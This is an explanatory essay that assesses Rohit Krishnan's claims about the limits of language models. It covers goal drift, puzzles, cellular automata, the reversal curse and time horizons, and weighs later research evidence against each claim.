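# Rohit Krishnan's claims about the limits and economics of language models, and how they have held up

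## The essays, their claims and how each is scored

Rohit Krishnan is an engineer and economist who writes about technology and business in the newsletter Strange Loop Canon. He has run a hedge fund and worked as a venture capitalist, and Freethink's *Rohit Krishnan* page lists him as chief product officer of the software company Bodo.ai. Much of his recent writing is about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Krishnan thinks they are extraordinary and expects them to change a lot of work. But he has doubted that their present design can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses loosely for a system that generalises well beyond its training data.

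His central essay on those doubts, Strange Loop Canon's *What can LLMs never do?* (2024), came out on 23 April. Krishnan looked for tasks that a schoolchild can manage but the best models of the day could not, such as Wordle, sudoku and a grid simulation called Conway's Game of Life. He attributed all the failures to "goal drift", in which the model loses track of what to attend to as the steps of a task add up. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the essay the same month in Marginal Revolution's *What can LLMs never do?* (2024), and wrote that he and Krishnan were both interested in the question.

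The follow-up, *Is AI hitting a wall?*, appeared on Strange Loop Canon on 14 December 2024. Krishnan answered "No" in its opening lines. He thought the gains from pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from unlabelled text, had probably stopped for now. He expected further progress from unused data, synthetic data, and models that spend longer on each answer. Krishnan lists both essays among his favourites on Strange Loop Canon, so it seems fair to hold him to them.

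*Epicycles all the way down* followed in November 2025. The title refers to Ptolemy's astronomy, which used circles upon circles to match the movements of the planets without the law of gravity that produces them. Krishnan summarised his thesis in a comment at Strange Loop Canon: LLMs mostly learn patterns and only sometimes the "underlying generators" of those patterns, which is why they still make silly mistakes. In surprisetalk's Hacker News thread on the essay, one commenter asked for "November 2025" to be added to the title because they considered the essay already out of date.

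Krishnan makes his economic claims in shorter pieces from 2024 to 2026. *The AGI economy is coming faster than you think*, a 2025 article for Freethink, is about jobs and the distribution of the gains from AI. He also published *Ads are inevitable in AI, and that's okay* (28 July 2025) and *The future of work is playing a videogame* (25 August 2025). The latest piece, *Homo Agenticus* (21 May 2026), is about AI agents as a new kind of economic actor.

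### How a model produces an answer

The 2024 essay rests on a premise about how LLMs compute, which needs some background. An LLM works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. To produce one new token, the software runs all the text so far through the network, layer by layer, and gets a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This run is called a forward pass. The software then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 forward passes.

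A network with *L* layers performs *L* steps in sequence on each pass, however hard the question, so a model that has to answer immediately gets *L* steps before it commits to the first token. The model also can't erase a token once it has written it, and every later pass takes that token as input. If it puts a wrong letter in the second cell of a crossword, it can only fill in the rest of the grid around that letter or start a new grid underneath.

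Chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, helps with both problems. The Game of Life, for example, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead in the next generation. If the model is asked for the tenth generation with no working, it has to do the equivalent of ten rounds of updating in *L* layers before it can output even the first cell. If it writes out generations one to nine first, each pass needs only nine cells from the previous grid and one application of the rule. With *n* tokens of working, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from *L* to roughly *n* × *L*. The model still can't erase a mistake, but it can write that the third row was wrong and redo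 it, and later passes will take in the correction along with the mistake.

Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting trick. In *Rohit Krishnan*, a 2026 interview on the Public Service Podcast, he recalled that people found they could improve a model's answers by asking it to go step by step, and he called the trick an evolutionary ancestor of today's reasoning models. A reasoning model is an LLM trained, largely by rewarding correct results, to write a long chain of thought without being asked to. OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In the same interview, Krishnan described an agent as basically a reasoning model with tools and somewhere to use them, such as a database, a place to run code or the internet.

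Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, that measured how much each step of a model's written reasoning contributed to its answers on benchmark mathematics questions. In leading open models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had almost no causal effect, so a long chain of reasoning doesn't prove that the model went back over anything. The other 40% to 70% did have some effect, which is enough for the argument about *n* × *L* to matter in practice.

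Krishnan's premise, in *What can LLMs never do?*, was that "Inference is always a single pass." Inference is the running of a trained model, and the premise holds for a single token but not for a whole answer, which takes one pass per token. Krishnan was aware of the difference, and two sentences later he added that feeding the earlier responses back in only leaves the next inference "starting from scratch as another single pass". Taken literally, that is also correct, because only the text carries over from pass to pass (the software stores intermediate results, but only to avoid recomputing them from that text). The argument omits that the text can hold the state of the computation, so that generation nine, once written out, is exactly what the model needs to produce generation ten.

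Krishnan also allowed an exception, writing in April 2024 that LLMs cannot stop, reason or revisit older answers "unless that process also is detailed in the training data". Reasoning models are roughly the result of training on that process, and they were a product by September. In December, in *Is AI hitting a wall?*, he credited models of the o1 type with the ability to search through possible solutions and backtrack, and he was especially pleased with o1's answers to the *New York Times* sudoku. He still thought that working token by token was the hard way to do it and that current models were generally bad at iterative reasoning, but he no longer described the best ones as "always a single pass".

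### Three strengths of "never"

The 2024 essay makes strong, medium and weak versions of its main claim, and scoring only one of them will give a misleading result.

The strong version of the claim is in the essay's title, where "never" covers all future LLMs. Krishnan supported this with an argument about how LLMs are designed. He distinguished problems that LLMs fail because the training data lacks the information from problems they fail "because of the way they're built", and thought most of what he saw reminded him of the second kind. At the end he wrote that AGI would need fundamental improvements in architecture and that scaling up existing models would not remove goal drift.

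His formal conclusion is more modest. He wrote that problems needing a long series of reasoning steps, especially when each step depends on earlier states, are beyond "LLMs as they are today". This claim is about GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and their contemporaries in the spring of 2024, so models from 2026 cannot refute it.

Elsewhere he conceded much more, including that better prompting, chain of thought, external memory, tools and other LLMs checking the output all reduce the failures. He quoted at length from a user of Devin, Cognition Labs' coding agent, who had used it to ship apps in languages the user barely knew. He wrote that it doesn't matter whether GPT can solve the Game of Life problem by itself, because "all that matters is that it can write programs to solve it". He said he believed that a model that learned when to write a program would come "close to AGI". This is hard to reconcile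 with his demand for a new architecture a few pages later, unless the difference between "close to AGI" and AGI is important. He did allow in the conclusion that, with enough workarounds, the results might be indistinguishable from AGI "in the regions we care about".

The essay also gives an example of an unqualified "never" that was quickly disproved. A week before the essay, the software engineer Victor Taelin said that GPTs would never solve the A::B problem, a puzzle he had devised, and offered $10,000 to anyone who proved him wrong. Someone claimed the money within a day. Krishnan commented that LLMs can clearly learn, but asked how anyone could tell whether a model had learned the rule or only a good imitation of it.

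Ten months after publication, a reader raised the point about tools in the comments at Strange Loop Canon, reporting that DeepSeek's R1 could now run the Game of Life in an ordinary chat and that models without chain of thought could write a script to do it. Krishnan replied that a model can obviously run it through a script, but the question had been whether it could do so without one, "since that denotes something about attention". Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer, the network design behind almost all LLMs, weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next.

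This is a fair reply about scripts, and it fits what he had written in April, but it doesn't address the reader's report that R1 had needed no script, only its own written reasoning. Krishnan did mention that someone had already got Claude 3 Opus to run elementary automata, the simpler one-dimensional kind, purely by chain of thought. But if written reasoning counts as doing it "without", the R1 report goes against his claim. Otherwise, his claim covers only what a network can do without writing out its steps, which is narrower than most readers of the title would have guessed.

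### The scoring rule

Krishnan has since made a good argument for being strict about conditions. In *Homo Agenticus*, he calls agents "scaffold-shaped" because changing the tools, memory, permissions or evaluator changes what the model is. If he is right, nobody can say whether an LLM can do a task without specifying the setup.

A score for one of his claims therefore needs the claim in his own words, its date, the models it covers, the conditions, and the evidence that has come in since. The conditions that matter are whether the model answers at once or writes out its reasoning, whether it has had fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the task), and whether it has tools such as a place to run code. There are five possible verdicts:

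- Right: the claim held under its conditions when he made it, and it still does.
- Wrong: the evidence contradicts the claim as he stated it, for the models and the period it covers.
- Right then but since overtaken: the claim was true of the models of its date, and later ones have passed it.
- Unresolved: the claim is clear enough, but the evidence is thin or mixed, or the date hasn't arrived.
- Too vague to score: no obvious result would count against it.

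When a 2026 model does something Krishnan said was beyond LLMs, his claim is scored "wrong" if he said it would always be beyond them. If he said only that it was beyond "LLMs as they are today", the claim was right and is scored "since overtaken".

On 23 April 2024, Krishnan wrote that LLMs "don't seem to be able to play Conway's Game of Life". He had tested small transformers he trained himself, a fine-tuned GPT, and GPT-4, Claude and Gemini in chat. For models with tools, the statement was already wrong, because ChatGPT had been able to run code since 2023 and the Game of Life takes a few lines of Python. Krishnan would presumably not object, since he conceded the point about programs in the same essay. For models without tools, the statement was right at the time as a claim about reliable play, since he reported that the chat models could work through the game one generation at a time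 but sometimes made errors. The reader's report about R1 suggests that this is no longer true, though one comment under a newsletter is weak evidence.

Some claims are too vague to score. Writing about *Epicycles all the way down*, Krishnan said that LLMs do learn underlying principles for some things, but that the process isn't "robust enough". He gave no threshold for "enough", so almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit. He also suggested, in a claim he marked as speculative, that the intelligence of these models is closer to that of a market than an individual.

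The verdicts don't measure whether Krishnan was as confident as he should have been. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)² over a set of forecasts, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Krishnan gave few probabilities or deadlines, so his score would depend mostly on guesses about the odds he had in mind. His most numerical piece, the Freethink article, describes a scenario in which AI adds one percentage point to global productivity every year from 2027. He wrote that the world would then be about 6% richer by 2030, while entry-level white-collar employment would shrink by perhaps 30%. (One point a year from 2027 through 2030 actually compounds to about 4%.) He didn't say how likely he thought any of this was. He also expected rapid adoption within "one to five years", but gave no probability for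 that either.

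## Word puzzles, grid simulations and reversed facts

### Word grids, Wordle and sudoku

Krishnan wanted a test that was easy to set and mark but hard for a model, so he chose word grids, which are small crosswords in which every row and column must be a word. He tried sizes from 3×3 to 5×5, and all the leading models failed, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They also failed at sudoku and at Wordle, where a player has six tries to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are correct, misplaced or absent. *What can LLMs never do?* describes these results only as failures, without success rates, so it's hard to say how close the models came.

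Krishnan thought a lack of data couldn't explain the failures, because the rules of Wordle were surely in the training set. He also ruled out tokenisation, because putting spaces between the letters didn't help. Letting the model try again with its earlier answers in view didn't help either, since it often restarted the whole grid when it only needed to change one cell. His own explanation was that each step of such a puzzle needs both memory and computation, and that a transformer can't fit this into its fixed number of layers.

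The argument about tokenisation is only half convincing. A model receives "slate" as one or two tokens and must have learned the spelling from other text. This can't explain the sudoku failures, because a digit in a grid normally has its own token. For the word puzzles, spacing out the letters shows the model the spelling, but most of what it has learned about which strings are words comes from ordinary, unspaced text. In a later Strange Loop Canon piece about testing models, Krishnan wrote that the mistakes went "far beyond just tokenisation issues", and one of his examples was models treating FLLED as a real word. But a system that rarely receives words letter by letter can be expected to make mistakes like missing a dropped letter.

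A reader's anecdote in the comments at Strange Loop Canon supports him better. The reader played Wordle with a DeepSeek model, which found "color" in three guesses and then failed on "vivid". After guessing "moldy", the model ruled out D as the fifth letter. When the reader asked where the D was, it correctly answered fourth but still ruled out the fifth position. The model had the spelling right but lost track of the clues, which is roughly what Krishnan thought was happening.

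Written reasoning helps with both problems. In a sample game on Snorkel AI's Wordle leaderboard, the model guesses "slate", writes out the feedback for each letter by position, and reaches "artsy" on the fourth turn. A single game proves little about reliability. Krishnan's later reports are more useful, because he had run these puzzles on many models. In December 2024 he praised o1 for its sudoku. In the piece about testing, written in early 2025 around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he reported that the new reasoning models did much better on his word puzzles too.

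Broader tests also show a gap between models with reasoning training and models without it. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 100 puzzle generators, one of them for 4×4 sudoku. On the hard settings, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 63.5% and DeepSeek's R1 59.5%, while the best models without reasoning training, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 41.5% and 40.3%. Even the strongest models stayed below 50% in the games category.

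Most of the published sudoku numbers come from much harder puzzles than the ones Krishnan meant. Sakana AI (2025), a Japanese research company, released the Sudoku-Bench benchmark in March 2025. Its puzzles range from simple sudokus that models of the time could solve to variants with their own rules, such as one that involves finding a rat's path through a maze of teleporters. World-class solvers can spend hours on the hardest ones before placing a digit. In May, Seely, Imajuku and colleagues (2025) reported in *Sudoku-Bench* that the best models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles unaided. The newsletter Generative AI Art later reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 33%, and in March 2026 The Aggregate Digest reported that GPT-5 led on the 9×9 puzzles with 25.7%. GPT-5 has had several successors since, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

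Sakana AI found that the models often placed digit after digit in steps that each looked consistent, ran into a contradiction near the end, and then either submitted the nearly finished grid or declared the puzzle impossible. Krishnan had complained in 2024 that a model can't stop halfway through a grid and recheck when something looks wrong. Reasoning models can recheck, but on hard puzzles they evidently didn't do it early or often enough.

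Some evidence also suggests that the design of the network matters. Karasawa and Ichikawa's 2026 conference paper, *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), compared LLMs with a hierarchical reasoning model, a recurrent network that updates an internal state many times before it answers. On 100 hand-made sudokus from the Japanese puzzle publisher Nikoli, recent LLMs did poorly and the recurrent network did well. This supports Krishnan, though less than it seems to, because such networks train on sudoku and can't do much else. Karasawa and Ichikawa also note that an LLM can solve these puzzles if it has tools such as code execution. Wizwand's *Sudoku Solving on Sudoku* lists two of OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models at 100% on an easier sudoku set in January 2026, but sudoku sets vary so much in difficulty that this doesn't show how they would do on the Nikoli puzzles.

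Krishnan's claim about word puzzles and ordinary sudoku was right in April 2024 for models without tools, though the evidence for the Wordle and word-grid part is mostly his own report. Later models have made the claim out of date. The sudoku part was wrong even then for models that could write and run code, since a sudoku solver is a short program. His explanation is still a fair account of why a model fails when it has to answer immediately.

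### Cellular automata

Krishnan then looked for a task with no language in it at all. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. Three cells can form eight patterns, so a table with eight entries defines the whole rule. This is Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
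|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 01101110, is the number 110 in binary, which gives the rule its name. In the row 00010, with zeros beyond both edges, the third cell has the pattern 001 and becomes 1. The fourth has 010 and stays 1, the fifth has 100 and stays 0, and the first two have 000 and stay 0. The next row is therefore 00110.

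The table for the Game of Life is only a little longer. It has 18 entries, one for each combination of a cell's state and number of live neighbours.

Krishnan fine-tuned a GPT model on rows of 32 cells, and it learned Rule 28 and then Rules 90 and 110, provided he removed all words from the examples and left only binary digits. It failed on rows of 64 or 96 cells, and it couldn't learn Life even on an 8×8 grid. He also trained his own small transformers, and over two weeks he tried smaller grids, different training settings, convolutional layers (which look at each cell together with its neighbours), separate encodings for horizontal and vertical position, and an extra input that carried over the previous step. None of it worked. He concluded that the networks were predicting the whole output at once without learning "the 5 or 8 rules" underneath, and he wrote that he'd be extremely interested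 if someone could solve the problem.

Life already had a reputation for being hard to learn, even for networks other than transformers. In *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) trained convolutional networks, which are designed to process each cell together with its neighbours. Fewer than half of the training runs succeeded when the networks had to predict three or more steps at once, even with networks up to 25 times the minimum size. A failed training run is therefore weak evidence of a limit of attention, or of generating text one token at a time.

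About three months after the essay, a post on the blog sidsite described a transformer that did learn Life from examples. It had one attention layer, one attention head and one small feed-forward layer. In a Hacker News thread copied at frontpage, its developer explained that the attention layer learns to average over each cell's 3×3 block, which gives the number of live neighbours, and the feed-forward layer then applies the rule. The developer ran the network on 10,000 random boards for 100 steps each and found no errors.

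Some commenters in the thread weren't satisfied, because correct answers don't prove that the network has the exact rule. One proposed checking all 512 possible 3×3 blocks. The developer replied that this wouldn't settle it, since cells elsewhere on the board could slightly shift the attention. A complete check of a 16×16 board would have to cover all 2^256 states. When the developer fixed the attention by hand to an exact 3×3 average, the rest of the network passed on every block. A million steps without an error is good evidence that the trained version is at least very close to the rule, and in Life a small deviation from the rule usually produces a wrong cell eventually.

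In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a bigger model, a 12-layer transformer, on 10,000 boards of 32×32 cells, each paired with its next state. It predicted almost every board's next state perfectly, 109 out of 110 according to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026). But when Berkovich and Buehler fed its outputs back in as inputs, it went wrong on three of their ten test boards. One or two incorrect cells were enough to make the simulation diverge. They concluded that the model approximates the algorithm very well but doesn't replicate it exactly, so Krishnan's suspicion of "some simulacrum of that rule" was reasonable on this point.

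*LifeGPT* also suggests one way an attempt like Krishnan's could fail. A version trained only on boards with about half the cells alive did badly on sparser boards, sometimes getting fewer than 80% of the cells right. Training on boards of every density fixed this. The developer of the one-layer model reported that success depended heavily on the random starting weights and the settings, and that the network made almost no progress for a long time before suddenly learning the task. Krishnan may have stopped too early or been unlucky. There may also have been a bug. He wrote that his small networks couldn't even learn a simple equation until he added start and stop tokens, and he implied that they failed on Rule 0, which a working network should learn almost immediately because every cell becomes 0 whatever its neighbours are.

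The closest thing to a rerun of his experiment came in September 2026. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, used an 8×8 grid, as he had, with edges that wrap around. They counted a run as correct only if all 512 cells over eight successive steps were right. Ordinary transformers with 2 to 8 layers managed this every time, as long as they learned a separate code for each position on the grid. A two-layer transformer with one-dimensional rotary positions, the kind that most language models use to mark the order of tokens, completed only 39.1% of runs, and 95% of its errors were in the cells along the border. When Guo and Liu encoded rows and columns separately, with no extra parameters, it went up to 100%. (Krishnan had tried something similar, so this can't be the whole reason for his failure.)

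They also set a harder task. A model saw eight frames produced by a rule it had not seen before, one of 262,144 possible rules, and had to work out the rule and continue the sequence. Ordinary transformers completed between 25.8% and 85.6% of these runs, and the largest wasn't the best. Giving each token its cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame raised the lowest score from 25.8% to 99.9%. Guo and Liu conclude that "structure buys reliability, not capability". That seems to me the right verdict on the architectural part of Krishnan's argument for this task. Design matters, as he thought, but the necessary change was a few hundred parameters inside a transformer.

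Another 2026 paper, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, directly addresses his remark about the underlying rules. The researchers hid the outputs for some of an automaton's input patterns throughout training, so the network could infer those outputs only from their effects on visible cells two or more steps later. They concluded that transformers can do this, which is hard to explain if a network only imitates the outputs it has seen.

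These results don't show whether a model that learns Life on one grid can run it on a larger one. The biggest board the one-layer model learned was 16×16, and it can't easily be run on a bigger one because it has a separate learned code for every cell. *LifeGPT* trained and tested on 32×32, and Guo and Liu on 8×8. A child who understands Life on a small board can play it on a large one. Krishnan's finding that a model tuned on 32 cells fails at 64 holds for that model, but whether the limit is general is unresolved.

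Krishnan had applied his claim about Life to LLMs "whether fine-tuned or specially trained". The claim was already wrong about specially trained transformers when he wrote it, because the one-layer model used only what was available in April 2024. It remains unresolved for fine-tuned chat models, since the replies all used networks trained from scratch. Krishnan revised his view in the later piece on Strange Loop Canon, where he said he had found that a model could learn any pattern with enough teaching but had trouble following a hundred steps.

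### The A::B prize

Victor Taelin's $10,000 challenge tested a similar claim. His A::B puzzle uses rows made up of four symbols, A#, #A, B# and #B. Whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other, the player rewrites them. A# #A and B# #B vanish, while A# #B becomes #B A#, and B# #A becomes #A B#. Take the row B# A# #B #A B#. Swapping the second and third symbols gives B# #B A# #A B#, then the two facing pairs vanish, leaving B#.

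Taelin thought GPTs would never solve the puzzle because it was new to them. In a passage quoted in Krishnan's *What can LLMs never do?*, he compared models with human brains, whose connections change all the time, and argued that attention was too rigid for a model to build the flexible circuits it would need. The person who won the money found a prompt that worked without any change to the weights or architecture, so Taelin's "never" was wrong for models that were already available to him.

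Krishnan's answer to this kind of success was that step-by-step instructions and worked examples put "the way to think about the answer into the prompt". He has a point, since a person had to find the right prompt and the model then followed it. But following a new procedure reliably was a large part of what Taelin had said GPTs couldn't do.

Stojanovski and colleagues later included the puzzle in *Reasoning Gym* under the name "ab", with 10 symbols on the easy setting and 25 on the hard one. The collection also has two tasks based on Life, one of which is about whether a pattern ever comes to a halt. Scores on that task are meaningless in the version that *Reasoning Core* (2026) audited, because a programming error gives full marks for any answer that isn't blank.

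### The reversal curse

Krishnan's third claim is that a model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't produce A when the question starts from B. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" won't automatically be able to say who the first woman in space was. He added that the best frontier models still had this problem. He was repeating a published result and reported no test of his own.

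Lukas Berglund and colleagues had named the reversal curse in 2023. They made up people and facts, such as a composer called Uriah Hawthorne who wrote *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on sentences that stated each fact in one order. The models could answer questions in that order, but when the order was reversed, they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The facts had to be fictional because the internet states most famous facts in both orders, which is also why any chatbot of 2024 could name the first woman in space. To test real facts that are stated mostly in one order, the researchers asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time.

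The cause is fairly easy to see in the training objective. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more probable after A, but it doesn't reward making A more probable after B. If "A is B" is in the prompt, however, and the question mentions B, attention can find the earlier B and pick up the A next to it. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

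In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave models the same made-up information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models generally handled reversals better when the information was in the prompt, though fine-tuning sometimes worked if the reversed facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a model write out inferences from the facts, including reversals, and adding these to the training data.

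Krishnan's claim was therefore right in April 2024 for facts that appeared in a model's training data in only one order. It would have been wrong for facts in the prompt, which he didn't discuss. Neither study tested a model from 2026, so it's unclear whether today's best models still have the curse. The curse also matters less than it did, because a model that can search the web can look up the parent's name, which puts the sentence it needs in its prompt.

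## Long tasks, scientific discovery and the need for new architectures

### Goal drift and the arithmetic of errors

Krishnan explained all of these failures with one idea, goal drift. In *What can LLMs never do?* he applied it to agents too. Because agents work through long sequences of steps, he thought they would be very hard to make reliable "without significant external scaffolding". Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, checks or repeated attempts.

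Long tasks are harder even without drift. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*, which falls to *s* when *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
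| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each extra nine of reliability lets a model complete tasks about ten times longer. Krishnan quoted the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who made much the same point on a podcast when he said agents hadn't taken off because they lacked "nines of reliability".

Strictly, drift means that *p* itself falls during the task. If a model starts at 99% and loses a tenth of a percentage point with every step, its chance of having made no errors falls to 50% after about 29 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 99%. Krishnan's essay doesn't separate drift from a constant error rate. He wrote that inference gets less reliable along a sequence, but also that errors appear at arbitrary points, which sounds more like a constant rate. He admitted that he didn't know why it happened.

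In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects with a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or knowledge from training. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of this group, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

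The researchers then edited the chat history to control how many of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Even when all of them were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which the researchers attributed to the length of the text. This drop nearly disappeared in the largest open models. Wrong answers in the history reduced accuracy further, even in the largest models, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A model that has learned to produce likely continuations of text will tend to follow a history full of errors with another error.

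The drift was real, but Krishnan attributed it to the model losing track of its goal. In this experiment, the model seems instead to have drifted because it imitated its own mistakes.

Reasoning models didn't have the problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the software removes the reasoning of earlier turns from the model's input. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, while telling them to check their answers helped only partly.

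In a final test, the models had to add up many numbers in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of the open models could add more than about six. With it, DeepSeek's R1 could add over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the arithmetic in the table, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. Addition is an easy case, though, because a model can split a sum into parts and do them in any order, whereas it has to work out the generations of the Game of Life in sequence. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including one about online shopping.

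### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures long tasks by how long they take people, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that duration. The time horizon is the duration at which the chance is 50%. It is about four minutes for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the models Krishnan was testing in April 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

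The exact figures are uncertain. METR (2026) noted in March that, with roughly 230 tasks, the error is often a factor of two in each direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move horizons by a factor of 2.3, though the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so the early growth from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But an increase from four minutes to 27 hours is a factor of about 400, far larger than any of these corrections.

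The shape of the curve also gives some evidence about drift. If errors came at a constant rate per minute of work, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8). If the error rate rose during a task, the ratio would be smaller. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. METR warned that its curve exaggerates this gap, and that other reasonable fits would lower the 50% figure for recent models by up to 35% and raise the 80% figure by up to 100%. Even with both corrections at their maximum, the ratio is about 4.5, still above 3.1.

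So models do better on long tasks than we would expect from their errors on short ones, whereas drift would make them do worse. Models could still drift within a single task. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and that alone would flatten the curve. Agents may also be catching some of their own mistakes.

OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with company data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

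Drift decreased, and reasoning training removed it on at least one simple task. The rest of the improvement came from lower error rates. Krishnan's claim that long sequences made agents unreliable was right in April 2024, but later models have made it outdated for well-specified software tasks. Whether it still holds for messier work is unresolved. It's also unclear how much scaffolding today's agents need, since METR tests them with tools.

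### Does AGI need a new architecture?

Krishnan concluded in 2024 that AGI would need "fundamental architectural improvements". He thought bigger models and new designs like Jamba, which combines attention with layers that carry a compressed summary of earlier text, would be faster and more reliable, but he didn't expect them to solve goal drift or the lack of generalisation.

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and have given them tools, ways to keep notes, and longer context windows. None of this requires a new architecture. A transformer that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and runs some Python still predicts one token at a time. The leading companies publish little about their architectures, so they may have made larger changes that outsiders can't see. Sinha and colleagues found one hint that architecture matters. Qwen3-Next,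 which mixes standard attention with another type of layer, did better on their adding task than larger models with attention alone. But Qwen3-Next is roughly the same kind of hybrid as Jamba, and Krishnan had already said that kind wouldn't be enough.

Krishnan was right that scaling alone wouldn't fix goal drift. The larger models in the adding experiment kept going for more turns, but their size didn't eliminate self-conditioning. But he wrongly inferred that the fix had to be a new architecture, when a change in training was enough.

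His claim about AGI is too vague to score, because he never said what would count as AGI or which changes would be "fundamental". A reader at Strange Loop Canon compared the problem to the story of stone soup, in which a cook starts with a stone and adds ingredients until it really is soup. The reader thought that if developers keep adding new training methods and interactive learning to an LLM, at some point it becomes a new kind of model. On that view, Krishnan's claim could hardly be proved wrong, because any system good enough to be AGI would have enough additions to count as new.

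Krishnan had also set a much easier standard when he called a model that knows when to write a program "close to AGI". Agents now do this routinely without the new architecture, so by his own standard AGI should be close.

On the Public Service Podcast in 2026, Krishnan compared an agent to a very smart graduate student who is scared for their job and always on day one. An employee learns the work over two months, he said, but an agent on day 60 is "basically day one with a lot of Markdown files", meaning its saved notes. He said nobody had solved continuous learning. This objection is better than the one from 2024 because it is easier to test. It would be wrong if an agent with the same kind of network learned a job over several weeks about as well as a new employee does.

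### "Is AI hitting a wall?"

Krishnan's answer in December 2024 was no, and he was right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later found that progress on several measures of capability had sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. METR (2026) estimated in January that its horizons had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, and the November figure is somewhat shorter, at 3.6 months. METR also assessed progress inside Anthropic, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate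 properly.

In *Is AI hitting a wall?*, Krishnan named three sources of further progress: reasoning, synthetic data, and unused data such as video, conversations and recordings of robots at work. Reasoning is the best supported, given the timing that Epoch AI found. Synthetic data probably mattered too. Krishnan's example was to have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run them, and use the results in training, which is close to how developers now train models to code. It's hard to separate the gains from synthetic data and reasoning, since the same training produces both. There is little public evidence on how much the third source has contributed.

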